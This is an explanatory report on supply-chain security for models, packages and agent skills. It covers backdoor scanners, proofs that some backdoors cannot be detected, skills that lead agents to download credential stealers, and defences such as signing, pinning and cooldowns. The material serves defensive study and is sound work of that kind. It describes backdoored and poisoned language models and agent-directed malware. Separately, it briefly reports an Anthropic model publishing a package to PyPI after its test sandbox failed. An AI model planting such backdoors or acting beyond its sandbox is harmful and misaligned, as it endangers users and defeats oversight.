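Tanveer makes a more modest claim for his scanner, Neural Sentinel, which combines weight analysis with running the model. The scanner compares the model's weights with those of a trusted base, if one is available. It also tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activations, and checks whether the output contains a request for an action such as starting a program or downloading a file. It labels a model "backdoored" only if it finds strong evidence of such a request, and "suspicious" if it finds weaker evidence, including odd weights.

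Of the 22 models, the scanner labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored". It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", and cleared none. Tanveer presents this as evidence that the scanner can help investigators sort models, but not that it can approve them. Even the results for the "backdoored" verdict may be too favourable, because he had refined the rules on the same models. No clean model received that verdict, but with only 17 of them, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 16%.

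The "suspicious" label is not useful here because every clean model received it. The "backdoored" verdict is more useful because it comes with a candidate trigger and the output it produced, which a reviewer can try to reproduce. An unusual row of weights doesn't give the reviewer an input to test. For one model, the scanner found a token that made the model request the Windows program Notepad, and a reviewer can enter the same token to see whether the request appears again.

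## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Trigger searches and weight scanners look for marks that known backdoors leave, so they would miss a backdoor that left no mark. Cryptographers have proved that such backdoors can exist in some kinds of model if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. So far, the proofs do not cover ordinary language models published as plain weights.

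### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs. Its example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any decision it wants on any application by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. It could then sell approvals to the bank's customers. This backdoor has no fixed trigger phrase, because the key determines how to alter each application.

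The definition compares two training procedures, an honest one and one that plants a backdoor. An inspector receives a model from one of them and runs a test on it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model) ≈ 0

The first probability is the test's recall and the second is its false positive rate. An efficient scanner can therefore flag models with these backdoors only about as often as it flags clean ones. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The limit applies even to efficient tests that nobody has invented yet, but not to an exhaustive search through all possible keys, which would take far too long.

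Measuring accuracy is also an efficient test, so a model with an undetectable backdoor must be about as accurate as an honest one.

### Inspectors who can only query the model

The first theorem covers inspectors who can send inputs to a model and see its answers but can't look inside it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor in any model without such an inspector being able to detect it. They assume only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Much of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption.

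The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can make. The backdoored model contains only the public key, so it can check inputs for the attacker's signature without revealing how to make one. An inspector's test inputs will practically never carry a valid signature, so the model responds to them as a version without the backdoor would. Even someone who has seen several inputs that trigger the backdoor can't produce a new one.

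This theorem is most relevant to models that people use through an online service. Someone who downloads a model's weights might notice the checking mechanism, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. Even then, no efficient search can find a trigger, which is an input on which the backdoored and original models disagree.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applied the mechanism to image classification and found that processing the signatures took considerable extra computation.

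Fine-tuning may not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that the usual method of further training leaves it unchanged. The rebuilt network has one extra layer and is proportionately larger.

### Inspectors who can read the weights

The second theorem holds even when the inspector can see all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is strictly stronger because the inspector can still run every test that needs only queries.

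Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for only two simple kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. For the first, random Fourier features, they assume that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. For the second, which uses a common type of unit called a ReLU, they assume that no efficient method can find a planted clique, a group of fully interconnected points hidden in a large random network.

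In both cases the attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could demand proof that the company had run the procedure correctly and still receive a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

The lattice version of the backdoor is undetectable, but its key gives the owner no advantage over other attackers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

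Both kinds of network also differ greatly from the models people download from Hugging Face. Modern models have many layers, and training changes their weights throughout. The proofs require a precise description of how honest weights are distributed, which is available for random weights but not for trained ones.

### Extensions to larger networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee for visible weights to neural networks in general. The proof assumes that developers scramble their models before release using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method that hides how a program works without changing what it does. Honest developers must do this too, or a scrambled model would itself be suspicious. For language models, the proof also assumes a way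 of hiding a secret code in an ordinary-looking prompt.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and this kind of obfuscation remains far too inefficient for practical use. A registry could also refuse obfuscated models. This would affect hardly any honest publishers, and attackers could no longer hide a backdoor in the way the theorem requires.

Another approach, by Draguns and colleagues in 2024, builds cryptographic functions into a language model's weights. No efficient inspector can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to the weights. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the method does not make the backdoor fully undetectable when the weights are visible. An inspector might still be able to tell that someone had tampered with the model.

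*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers pre-trained image classifiers, including modern vision transformers. Its proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient test can detect slight extra variation along one hidden direction in random data. Under that assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a copy of the honest one with random noise added to its weights. An inspector who had the original could see that the weights had changed, but not whether the change was harmless noise or a backdoor.

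In experiments, three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average gap of 0.12 between recall and false positive rate. But the backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and a user who knew the original score might notice the larger losses.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee for deep networks, one that holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. Their backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. If the first layer turns n input numbers into m, the gap between any test's recall and its false positive rate is at most roughly

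√(m/n)

leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. The gap is small only if the first layer compresses the input heavily. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on small pictures of clothing, with 784 inputs reduced to 256. The formula then gives about 0.57, which would leave plenty of room for a useful test. They have not calculated the exact value. By the same rough formula, a gap of 1% would require the first layer to compress the input 10,000-fold.

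### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

Most language-model backdoors that researchers study come from poisoned training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that these backdoors can't have the protection that a secret key gives in cryptography. If a model learns its trigger rule only from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn the rule with no more errors than the attacker's model makes. So an attacker can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for any defender to learn.

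Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together with the easier rule, but both stayed at chance with the cryptographically hard one.

This is more useful after an attack than before release, because the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and an inspector of a new upload normally has none that do. Kaneko also stresses that reconstructing a known backdoor's rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof also does not apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, and someone who uploads their own model to a registry can do either.

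### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, comparing this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs.

Their method builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each of the three steps goes wrong at most 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. A wrong answer planted for one sum would do little damage, since the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

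The same idea works on a suspect model if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. For a nearly linear function, the user picks random points that lie on a line with the input of interest, queries the model at those points and calculates the answer from its outputs. Repeating this several times and taking the median limits the effect of planted errors. The method works no matter how the attacker has tampered with the model, provided the model is accurate on most inputs, which the user can check with a small test set.

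The table gives the costs for a function of n inputs.

| The correct answers are close to | What the user gets | Queries to the suspect model | Trusted labelled examples | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function | A whole clean model | Polynomial in n for the main example | Needed | At most a constant factor |
| A linear function | One clean answer at a time | Independent of n | None | About 20n |
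| A polynomial of degree d | One clean answer at a time | Proportional to d, independent of n | None | About (nd²)^d, ignoring constants |

A Fourier-heavy function, such as a shallow decision tree, is a weighted sum of simple on-off patterns in which no pattern has a very small weight. The method uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from trusted data, so the attacker's choices don't carry over into the clean model.

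The growth in error can make the other two methods impractical. With 100 inputs, cleaning a linear model could turn an error of 0.001 into one of 2. For a polynomial of degree two, the error could grow about 160,000-fold. If the noise in the true data is harmless, a refined linear method reduces the growth to about n^0.9 for n inputs, or roughly 63-fold for 100, but it needs some labelled examples.

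No one has shown that a language model's correct answers fit any of these classes. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

The 2022 paper had already suggested a simpler remedy, which is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes to trigger the backdoor. An attacker who knows the noise level can plan for a larger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

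### When a defender can win

Instead of asking whether a whole model is safe, a defender can check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function from some class, along with a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the honest function on at most a share ε of inputs.
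4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

The class is defendable if the defender can win with high probability. For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability is

max(1/2, 1 − c·d·ε)

where c stands for a constant factor and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible combination of yes and no answers. Ignoring the constant, if d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender wins about 99.9% of the time. If it affects one input in 1,000, the defender may do no better than guessing.

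A backdoor that changes fewer outputs is easier to catch, because a function that agrees with the clean one almost everywhere and still differs on a randomly chosen input has to be unusual for its class. The defender can learn more typical functions from samples of the suspect function's behaviour and check whether they match its output on that input.

That strategy can take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. Some classes, such as decision trees with uniformly random inputs, allow an even faster defence, which only checks whether the input leads down an unusually long path. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for programs in general, represented as circuits of moderate size. Where ordinary neural networks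 fall between these cases is unknown.

The positive results depend on the trigger being random. If attackers could choose the trigger, as they usually can in practice, they could make defence impossible. The game also concerns a monitor that runs while the model is in use, so a registry could not use even a winning strategy to decide whether to publish a file.

### What a clean scan can certify

The theorems prove only that undetectable backdoors can exist, and there are no known cases of their use. The attackers caught on Hugging Face so far have relied on hidden programs and altered chat templates, which take much less skill. Their success gives others little reason to turn to cryptography. But the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody uses these backdoors, since a scan would not find one and its owner might use it rarely.

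A clean scan therefore lowers the risk only from the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can catch. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and one in ten of those backdoors is undetectable. A scanner that catches 90% of the rest would reduce the risk for a model it passes to about 1 in 5,300. Even a scanner that caught all the rest would reduce it only to about 1 in 10,000. Because nobody knows what share of backdoors is undetectable, a registry can report how well its scanner does on known attacks, but it can't certify that a model has no backdoor.

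## When what runs is not what was checked

Even a correct verdict covers only the inspected files, as they were at inspection. A publisher can change a plugin the next day, and a company that has tested a model may compress it before using it. In some of the most serious incidents of 2026, the version the registry first accepted was harmless.

### Updates that turn harmful

Developers download axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, more than 100 million times a week. On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's npm account and published two releases that installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the computer. npm removed them after roughly three hours, according to Tafani-Dereeper (2026). VentureBeat reports that the security company Huntress saw the first infection after 89 seconds and confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among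 its customers.

Reading the project's public source code would not have exposed the attack. Trend Micro found that the attacker published straight to npm with a stolen access token and left no trace in the GitHub repository. Such releases also spread without anyone choosing to install them. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites earlier research that found most projects declare their dependencies in a way that accepts compatible new versions automatically.

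An item can also become harmful after it changes owners. The developer of The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with about two million users, sold it in June 2020. Google disabled it in February 2021 and told users that it contained malware. A skill can be hijacked by anyone who gains control of its repository. *Plugin4Shell* reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through repository takeovers, affecting 134,000 agents. Both figures come from the paper's publisher, AIR, which sells security products for agents.

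Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes the clearest case among skills. On 2 July 2026 an attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name. Three days later the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker added setup instructions that had agents download and run a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The skills were among the marketplace's trending items that day. Zenity noticed them late on 1 August, and the platforms removed them within 12 hours of its report. The harmful version had been available for about 22 days.

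The install counters for these skills passed 1.7 million in total. That figure combines several skills and includes repeat installs and installs from before 11 July, so it isn't a count of victims. It may also be inflated. One skill already showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, when the copied repository was three days old, and Snyk's researchers had warned that publishers can manipulate such counts.

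In July, the same attacker published two Python packages on PyPI with variants of the same password stealer. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, compared with three weeks on skills.sh. Two packages are a small sample, but the difference is large. PyPI's outside researchers probably explain part of it, and the attacker also benefited on skills.sh from a listing that had started out clean.

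### Instructions kept somewhere else

A skill's behaviour can change without any change to its files if it tells the agent to follow a web page. In June 2026 AIR tested this with a skill that claimed to build landing pages using a Google design tool and referred agents to a documentation page that AIR controlled. The Hacker News (2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those on skills.sh. A marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars on GitHub accepted it after a few days. The page was harmless during review, and AIR changed it later.

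AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time. The altered page only made agents send AIR the user's email address. The scanners' verdicts were correct for the files they received, but those same files later led agents to run a stranger's program.

Nobody has to plan such a change in advance. Documentation writers often use invented web addresses as placeholders, and someone else can register them. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold found such addresses in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub. Some visitors to these addresses ended up on scam pages. The people who wrote those skills may have meant no harm.

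### Weights altered after inspection

Users often change a model after downloading it. The most common change is quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer possible values to save memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits, where each stored number has only 16 possible values. Some users also merge several fine-tuned models into one or train a model further on their own data.

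Researchers have built models that behave normally in tests and misbehave after being quantised, merged or fine-tuned. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) report that the quantised and unquantised versions of the same model differed by 88.7 percentage points in how often they wrote insecure code, and by 85.0 points in how often they inserted content the attacker had chosen. *From Purity to Peril* (2025) describes models whose backdoors worked no better than chance before merging and almost every time afterwards. In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) found unwanted advertising and weakened safety training in models that users had fine-tuned on harmless data.

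These are laboratory results, but they suggest that a clean test of the original weights gives only limited assurance to someone who runs a compressed copy. Rounding also changes nearly every number in the file, which makes a small planted change harder to detect with a weight scanner.

### Fixing a version by its hash

One remedy for unwanted updates is to pin an installation to one exact version. The pin should use a hash, a short string calculated from the content, because different content practically always has a different hash. A version name is weaker because whoever controls the repository can attach it to other files. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) reports that attackers did this in June 2026 to codfish/semantic-release-action, a widely used component for automated releases.

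Many plugins are not pinned. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that a plugin can come with no version pin or content hash, so anyone who reinstalls it gets whatever the repository contains at that moment. A marketplace can pin such a plugin by recording the hash of the version it reviewed.

A flaw called Plugin4Shell, which AIR made public on 17 September 2026, defeated version pinning. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would report that the plugin had installed correctly. Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so a user with a reviewed and pinned plugin could receive the different code without doing anything.

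The marketplace could not fully solve the problem, because the agent does the fetching. The repair itself is small. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes it as one line that compares the code on disk with the pin and stops if they differ. Getting it to users has been harder. AIR told all four companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages in late September:

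| Agent | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, though the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

GitHub's Copilot documentation described a pinned plugin as safe from later changes to the repository. A security team that relied on that description would have had no reason to investigate further.

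Even a working pin preserves whatever was present at review, including malware the reviewer missed and security holes the publisher has since fixed. It also doesn't control the content of web pages the plugin reads, so AIR's test skill would have behaved the same with a perfect pin.

### Waiting before installing a new version

A waiting period, or cooldown, gives other people time to find the malware first. For hijacked packages the evidence is good. *A Difference Without a Distinction* examined 41 malicious releases in package registries:

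| Waiting period | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 |
|---|---|
| One day | 36 (88%) |
| Seven days | 40 (98%) |

Most of the benefit therefore comes on the first day, and *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) found that six more days would have kept out only four more releases. Nesbitt (2026) cites a less favourable count by the developer William Woodruff, who found that eight of ten attacks had lasted less than a week. The two counts use different units, releases and attacks, and one attack can produce several releases. Five of the 41 releases came from two packages.

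Since July 2026, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has by default waited three days before proposing a routine update, as GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* supports the delay with examples of hijacked packages that people caught within hours. npm's installer has offered an optional waiting period since February 2026, and its competitors pnpm and Yarn added one in September 2025, according to Datadog Security Labs. The abstract of a talk at an October conference of OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, says that nobody had yet used evidence to work out how long the delay should be.

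The main objection, which Willison (2025) discusses, is that waiting to install updates also delays security fixes. Dependabot therefore proposes security updates immediately, but this works only if someone has announced that the update fixes a security problem. A fix released as quietly as Claude Code's repair for Plugin4Shell would look like any other update.

A waiting period also works only if other people examine new releases during it. Otherwise, a three-day wait just delays the malware by three days. This was not a problem in the axios case, since Trend Micro reports that automated scanners flagged the harmful component within minutes. But many of the LiteLLM reports came from users, and a general delay might have slowed those reports down.

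Some malware stays available longer than any delay a developer would accept. Toda and Mori describe a package that stole cloud access keys and stayed on PyPI for more than three years. Such cases are rare in the counts above, but those counts can include only malicious releases that somebody found. Attackers can also try to get around the delay by adding a file to an old release. PyPI now blocks this by refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old.

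A delay of a few days looks much less useful for skills. Someone who applied a seven-day wait to the Paperclip skills on 18 July would have installed the malicious version, which stayed up for another two weeks. Many skills also have no numbered releases to count the days from.

### Scanning again and testing the deployed file

Re-scanning can catch an item that turned harmful after its first check. The malicious instructions in the Paperclip skills were in plain text inside the skill folders from 11 July, so a scanner that examined the changed files could have detected them. ClawHub re-scans its active skills daily, which would limit the exposure to about a day if the scanner recognised the change. Given the scanners' record on disguised skills, that is far from certain.

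Scanning the same files again won't detect a change to a web page they link to. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found AIR's test skill still online on 23 September, three months after AIR described it publicly. A scanner could also follow the links, but it may not get the same page an agent gets. The scam pages Manifold discovered appeared only to some visitors, and a page can change again an hour after the scan.

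Late detection also leaves installed copies in place. TechRadar reports that people who had installed the Paperclip skills had to remove them by hand.

With models, a company can avoid much of the problem by testing the exact file it will run. This means compressing, merging or fine-tuning the model before testing it, then recording the file's hash to confirm later that it hasn't changed. A model released in nine compressed versions therefore needs nine sets of tests. Registries can't test the files that users compress on their own computers.

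### Limits on what an agent may do

If a harmful update gets through all of this, the damage depends on what the agent can reach. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recommends running coding agents in a sandbox, with reduced privileges and no direct access to long-lasting passwords and keys. It also recommends turning off automatic plugin updates where the agent doesn't properly verify them.

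A sandbox would have given partial protection against the password stealer in the Paperclip campaign. On Mac and Linux computers, the stealer looked for files in 127 places, 71 in the user's home folder and 56 in the project the agent was working on. A sandbox that confined the agent to the project would have hidden the places in the home folder but left those in the project exposed, because a coding agent has to read the project. Keeping passwords out of project files would reduce that risk, and so would blocking connections to unknown servers, although an agent that installs software needs some access to the internet.

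Limits of this kind don't stop a skill from misusing the access its job requires. The ClawHub adviser, for example, steered users towards commission-paying products just by giving advice.

### What a perfect check at first upload could have stopped

The eight incidents below give a rough idea of how much malware a registry would have stopped with a check that recognised every harmful file but ran only once, when an item first arrived. All eight became public in 2026 and involved working malware on a public registry. The list includes only cases with a fairly detailed public account of how the harmful version got there, so it is not a random sample. It excludes researchers' tests and counts a campaign once for each registry it used.

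| Incident | Registry | Harmful from the first version? | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| axios | npm | No | At least 135 systems at one security company's customers |
| LiteLLM | PyPI | No | More than 119,000 downloads |
| Paperclip skills | skills.sh | No | 1.7 million installs, many of them repeats or earlier |
| The same attacker's Python packages | PyPI | Yes | Unknown |
| ClawHavoc | ClawHub | Yes | Unknown |
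| Package published by an Anthropic model | PyPI | Yes | 15 systems |
| Fake models with a password stealer | Hugging Face | Yes | No sign of real victims |
| GGUF models with a hidden Windows program | Hugging Face | Yes | 2,428 downloads |

The Anthropic model published its package during a security test whose isolation had failed. According to Trent, the model believed it was still in a simulation. For ClawHavoc and the two Hugging Face cases, I assume the attackers uploaded the harmful files at the start.

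The perfect check would have stopped five of the eight incidents, or a little over 60%. With so few cases, classifying one differently would change that share by more than ten points. The share also overstates the harm prevented, because the three incidents the check would have missed include the two with the highest reported reach, and the third involved one of the most popular packages on npm. Attackers who want many victims have good reason to take over something people already use.

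A one-day waiting period would have stopped the harmful versions of axios and LiteLLM, which lasted only hours. Together with the perfect first check, it would have left only the Paperclip skills. To stop those too, skills.sh would have needed to check every change to a skill before passing it on to users. Even that would not have stopped AIR's test skill, because its files stayed the same while the page they pointed to changed.

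## What signatures, build records and model lineage add

Provenance is evidence of who made an item, from what, and by what process. It can expose an attack that no scanner recognises. For example, a release that an attacker publishes with a stolen password may lack the signed record that came with all of the project's earlier releases.

A signature can show that a file is the one its publisher released, and a build record can show that a package came from particular source code. Showing how someone made a model is much harder, because nobody can repeat the training as they would a software build.

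### What an account name fails to prove

Hugging Face lists each model under its owner's account name, and many programs download models by that name alone. In 2025, Unit 42 reported that after an owner deleted an account, someone else could register the same name and put a different model at the old address. Programs that still used the address would then download the new model. Unit 42 found models with reusable account names in Google's and Microsoft's cloud model catalogues.

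Pinning the model to a hash would reveal the swap, but only to users who had already recorded the right hash. It doesn't help people who are downloading the model for the first time or updating to the next version. They can use a signature to check that a file they have never seen comes from the publisher they trust.

### Hashes, signatures and a public log

To sign a file, a program calculates the file's hash and signs the hash with the publisher's private key, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. A hash alone is weaker, because an attacker who replaces a file can usually replace the hash published next to it.

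Publishers who sign with a long-lived private key have to protect it for years, and a thief who gets it can sign malware with it. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a work email account, and receives a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that identity. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log. Someone who breaks into the account can still sign files, but Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the log makes such signatures visible to the real owner. The owner has to watch the log to notice them.

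Users also have to know whose signature to expect, because a valid signature proves only who signed the file. IBM therefore tells users of its Granite models to check the signature for one particular email address and login service.

### Signing a whole model

A model usually consists of several files, including weights, settings and a chat template. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard for signing them together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works like this:

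1. A program calculates a hash for every file in the model.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file.
4. The user's program checks the signature and the signer's identity.
5. It recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

The manifest also lets users check only the files they need. Someone who loads the safetensors weights can skip checking the pickle copy, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI).

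*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign the weights but not the templates and settings, which people treat as freely editable. A signature on the weights alone would not reveal a backdoor added to the chat template. If the publisher signs the whole folder and the user checks the signature just before running the model, any change made to the template after signing makes the check fail.

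CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could change it between training and publication. Zeng and colleagues also warn about employees who can alter weights before a company deploys them. Signing early leaves less time for such changes but doesn't protect the training itself. Google (2025) says that signatures let users trust a model on the assumption that nobody has compromised the systems that trained it.

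Several large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all its Command models on Hugging Face. IBM still describes signing as experimental. Google's model site, Kaggle, has tried a prototype that signs models automatically during upload, according to OpenSSF. Automatic signing takes no effort from publishers, but it can't detect changes made before the upload.

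Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes to a repository, but *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that the site had no stated policy on signing. The number of signed models on the site is unknown. It matters because an attacker can upload an unsigned model, and users can refuse unsigned models only if the publishers they depend on sign theirs.

### Build records for packages

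An attestation is a signed statement about how an item was built or by whom. Projects can submit attestations to npm and PyPI through trusted publishing. The project registers its automated release process with the registry, which then accepts uploads from that process without a stored password or token. GitHub (2025) announced that trusted publishing on npm also creates a provenance attestation automatically. A PyPI attestation links the uploaded file to a source repository, a release process and an exact version of the code. PyPI (2024) says it verifies each attestation at upload.

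SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a security standard that grades how far users can rely on build records. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing its signing keys. npm's provenance reaches Level 2, according to SLSA (2026).

Adoption figures vary widely depending on what is counted. The PyPI figures in this table come from PyPI and, for October, PyPI (2025). The npm figures come from *A Difference Without a Distinction*, and the last row comes from *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026).

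| What was counted | Share |
|---|---|
| PyPI files uploaded through trusted publishing in 2025 | over 20% |
| PyPI files uploaded through trusted publishing in October 2025 | over 25% |
| PyPI uploads with an attestation in 2025 | 17% |
| Popular npm packages with provenance | 51.4% |
| Randomly chosen npm packages with provenance | 25.9% |
| Packages whose latest release has an attestation, in each of four registries | 2.0–6.6% |

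The npm samples include only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, while the last row also covers packages that nobody has updated for a long time. A developer who mainly installs popular, active packages will therefore see attestations fairly often, but a registry that refused every package without an attestation would lose most of its contents.

### Attacks that a missing record exposes

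An attacker who uploads a release with a stolen token bypasses the project's usual release process, so the release may have no attestation. Since November 2025, the installer pnpm has offered a rule based on this, which refuses a release with weaker evidence than any earlier release of the same package. pnpm ranks a trusted publisher above provenance alone, and provenance above no record.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* applied the rule retrospectively to the 41 malicious releases in its study of waiting periods. These releases came from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. The rule would have blocked 17 releases from five of the attacks, including those on eslint-config-prettier and nx in 2025 and on axios in 2026. In the other seven attacks, the packages had no earlier attestations, so a missing one would not have triggered the rule. One of these packages, LiteLLM, adopted attestations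 only after it was attacked.

The rule would have blocked the five releases that a one-day wait would have let through, so the two together would have stopped all 41. This is encouraging, but the set of known attacks is small, and for two of the five attacks that the rule caught, the study had to infer that the malicious releases lacked an attestation.

A broader count is less favourable, with only 289 of 1,654 npm packages attacked since April 2023 (17.5%) having any such evidence before the attack. The rule would have blocked at most 12% of the 4,229 malicious versions. Attackers could also have satisfied the rule for 15 of the 17 releases it caught, using the access they already had.

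Honest maintainers sometimes publish by hand, which causes false alarms. With the rule switched on, pnpm could not install the latest version of 16 of 1,000 popular packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures. It was a genuine security fix that a maintainer published without provenance in 2023. Of the 4,516 public repositories that use the rule, 994 exempt this release.

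A registry could do the check for everyone. If a project declared that all its releases come from one process, the registry could reject uploads from anywhere else, and users would not have to infer this from the project's history. This policy would also have stopped the 17 releases in the study, but maintainers would have to send every urgent fix through the same process.

Projects that use trusted publishing can often still publish without it. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, cited this as one reason it considers trusted publishing unready for critical projects. It also noted that someone who takes over an account can switch the protection off. Axios had previously used a trusted publisher, but the attacker still published from a stolen account. npm's planned restrictions on access tokens should remove part of this weakness.

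### Malicious releases with valid records

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular collection of JavaScript tools. Every version carried a valid attestation that named the correct repository and release process. These records were accurate because the attackers had run their own code inside that process and used its identity to publish.

Some reports said that the packages met SLSA's Level 3. The SLSA project disputes this because the build service did not isolate jobs from one another. It argues that a Level 3 service would have blocked this route, though Level 3 would not have corrected the unsafe project settings that let the attackers in. GitHub has since closed part of the gap. It says that in June 2026 it limited the ability of less trusted jobs to change stored files that release jobs reuse.

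The same thing happened twice more that summer. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes an attack on 1 June in which more than 30 Red Hat packages carried both a password-stealing worm and valid provenance. In July, attackers used the release processes of AsyncAPI, another JavaScript project, to publish four malicious packages, according to White Cloud Security's *AsyncAPI CI/CD Compromise* (2026), which summarises research by Microsoft. *A Difference Without a Distinction* counts 119 malicious npm versions that came through projects' own trusted publishers, none of which the pnpm rule would have blocked.

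In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. Two came through the project's own release process. The other two came from someone with an old upload token and lacked the usual attestation, so a check for missing attestations would have caught only those two. Martin-Jones explains in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that responders later used the attestations to work out what the attackers had done.

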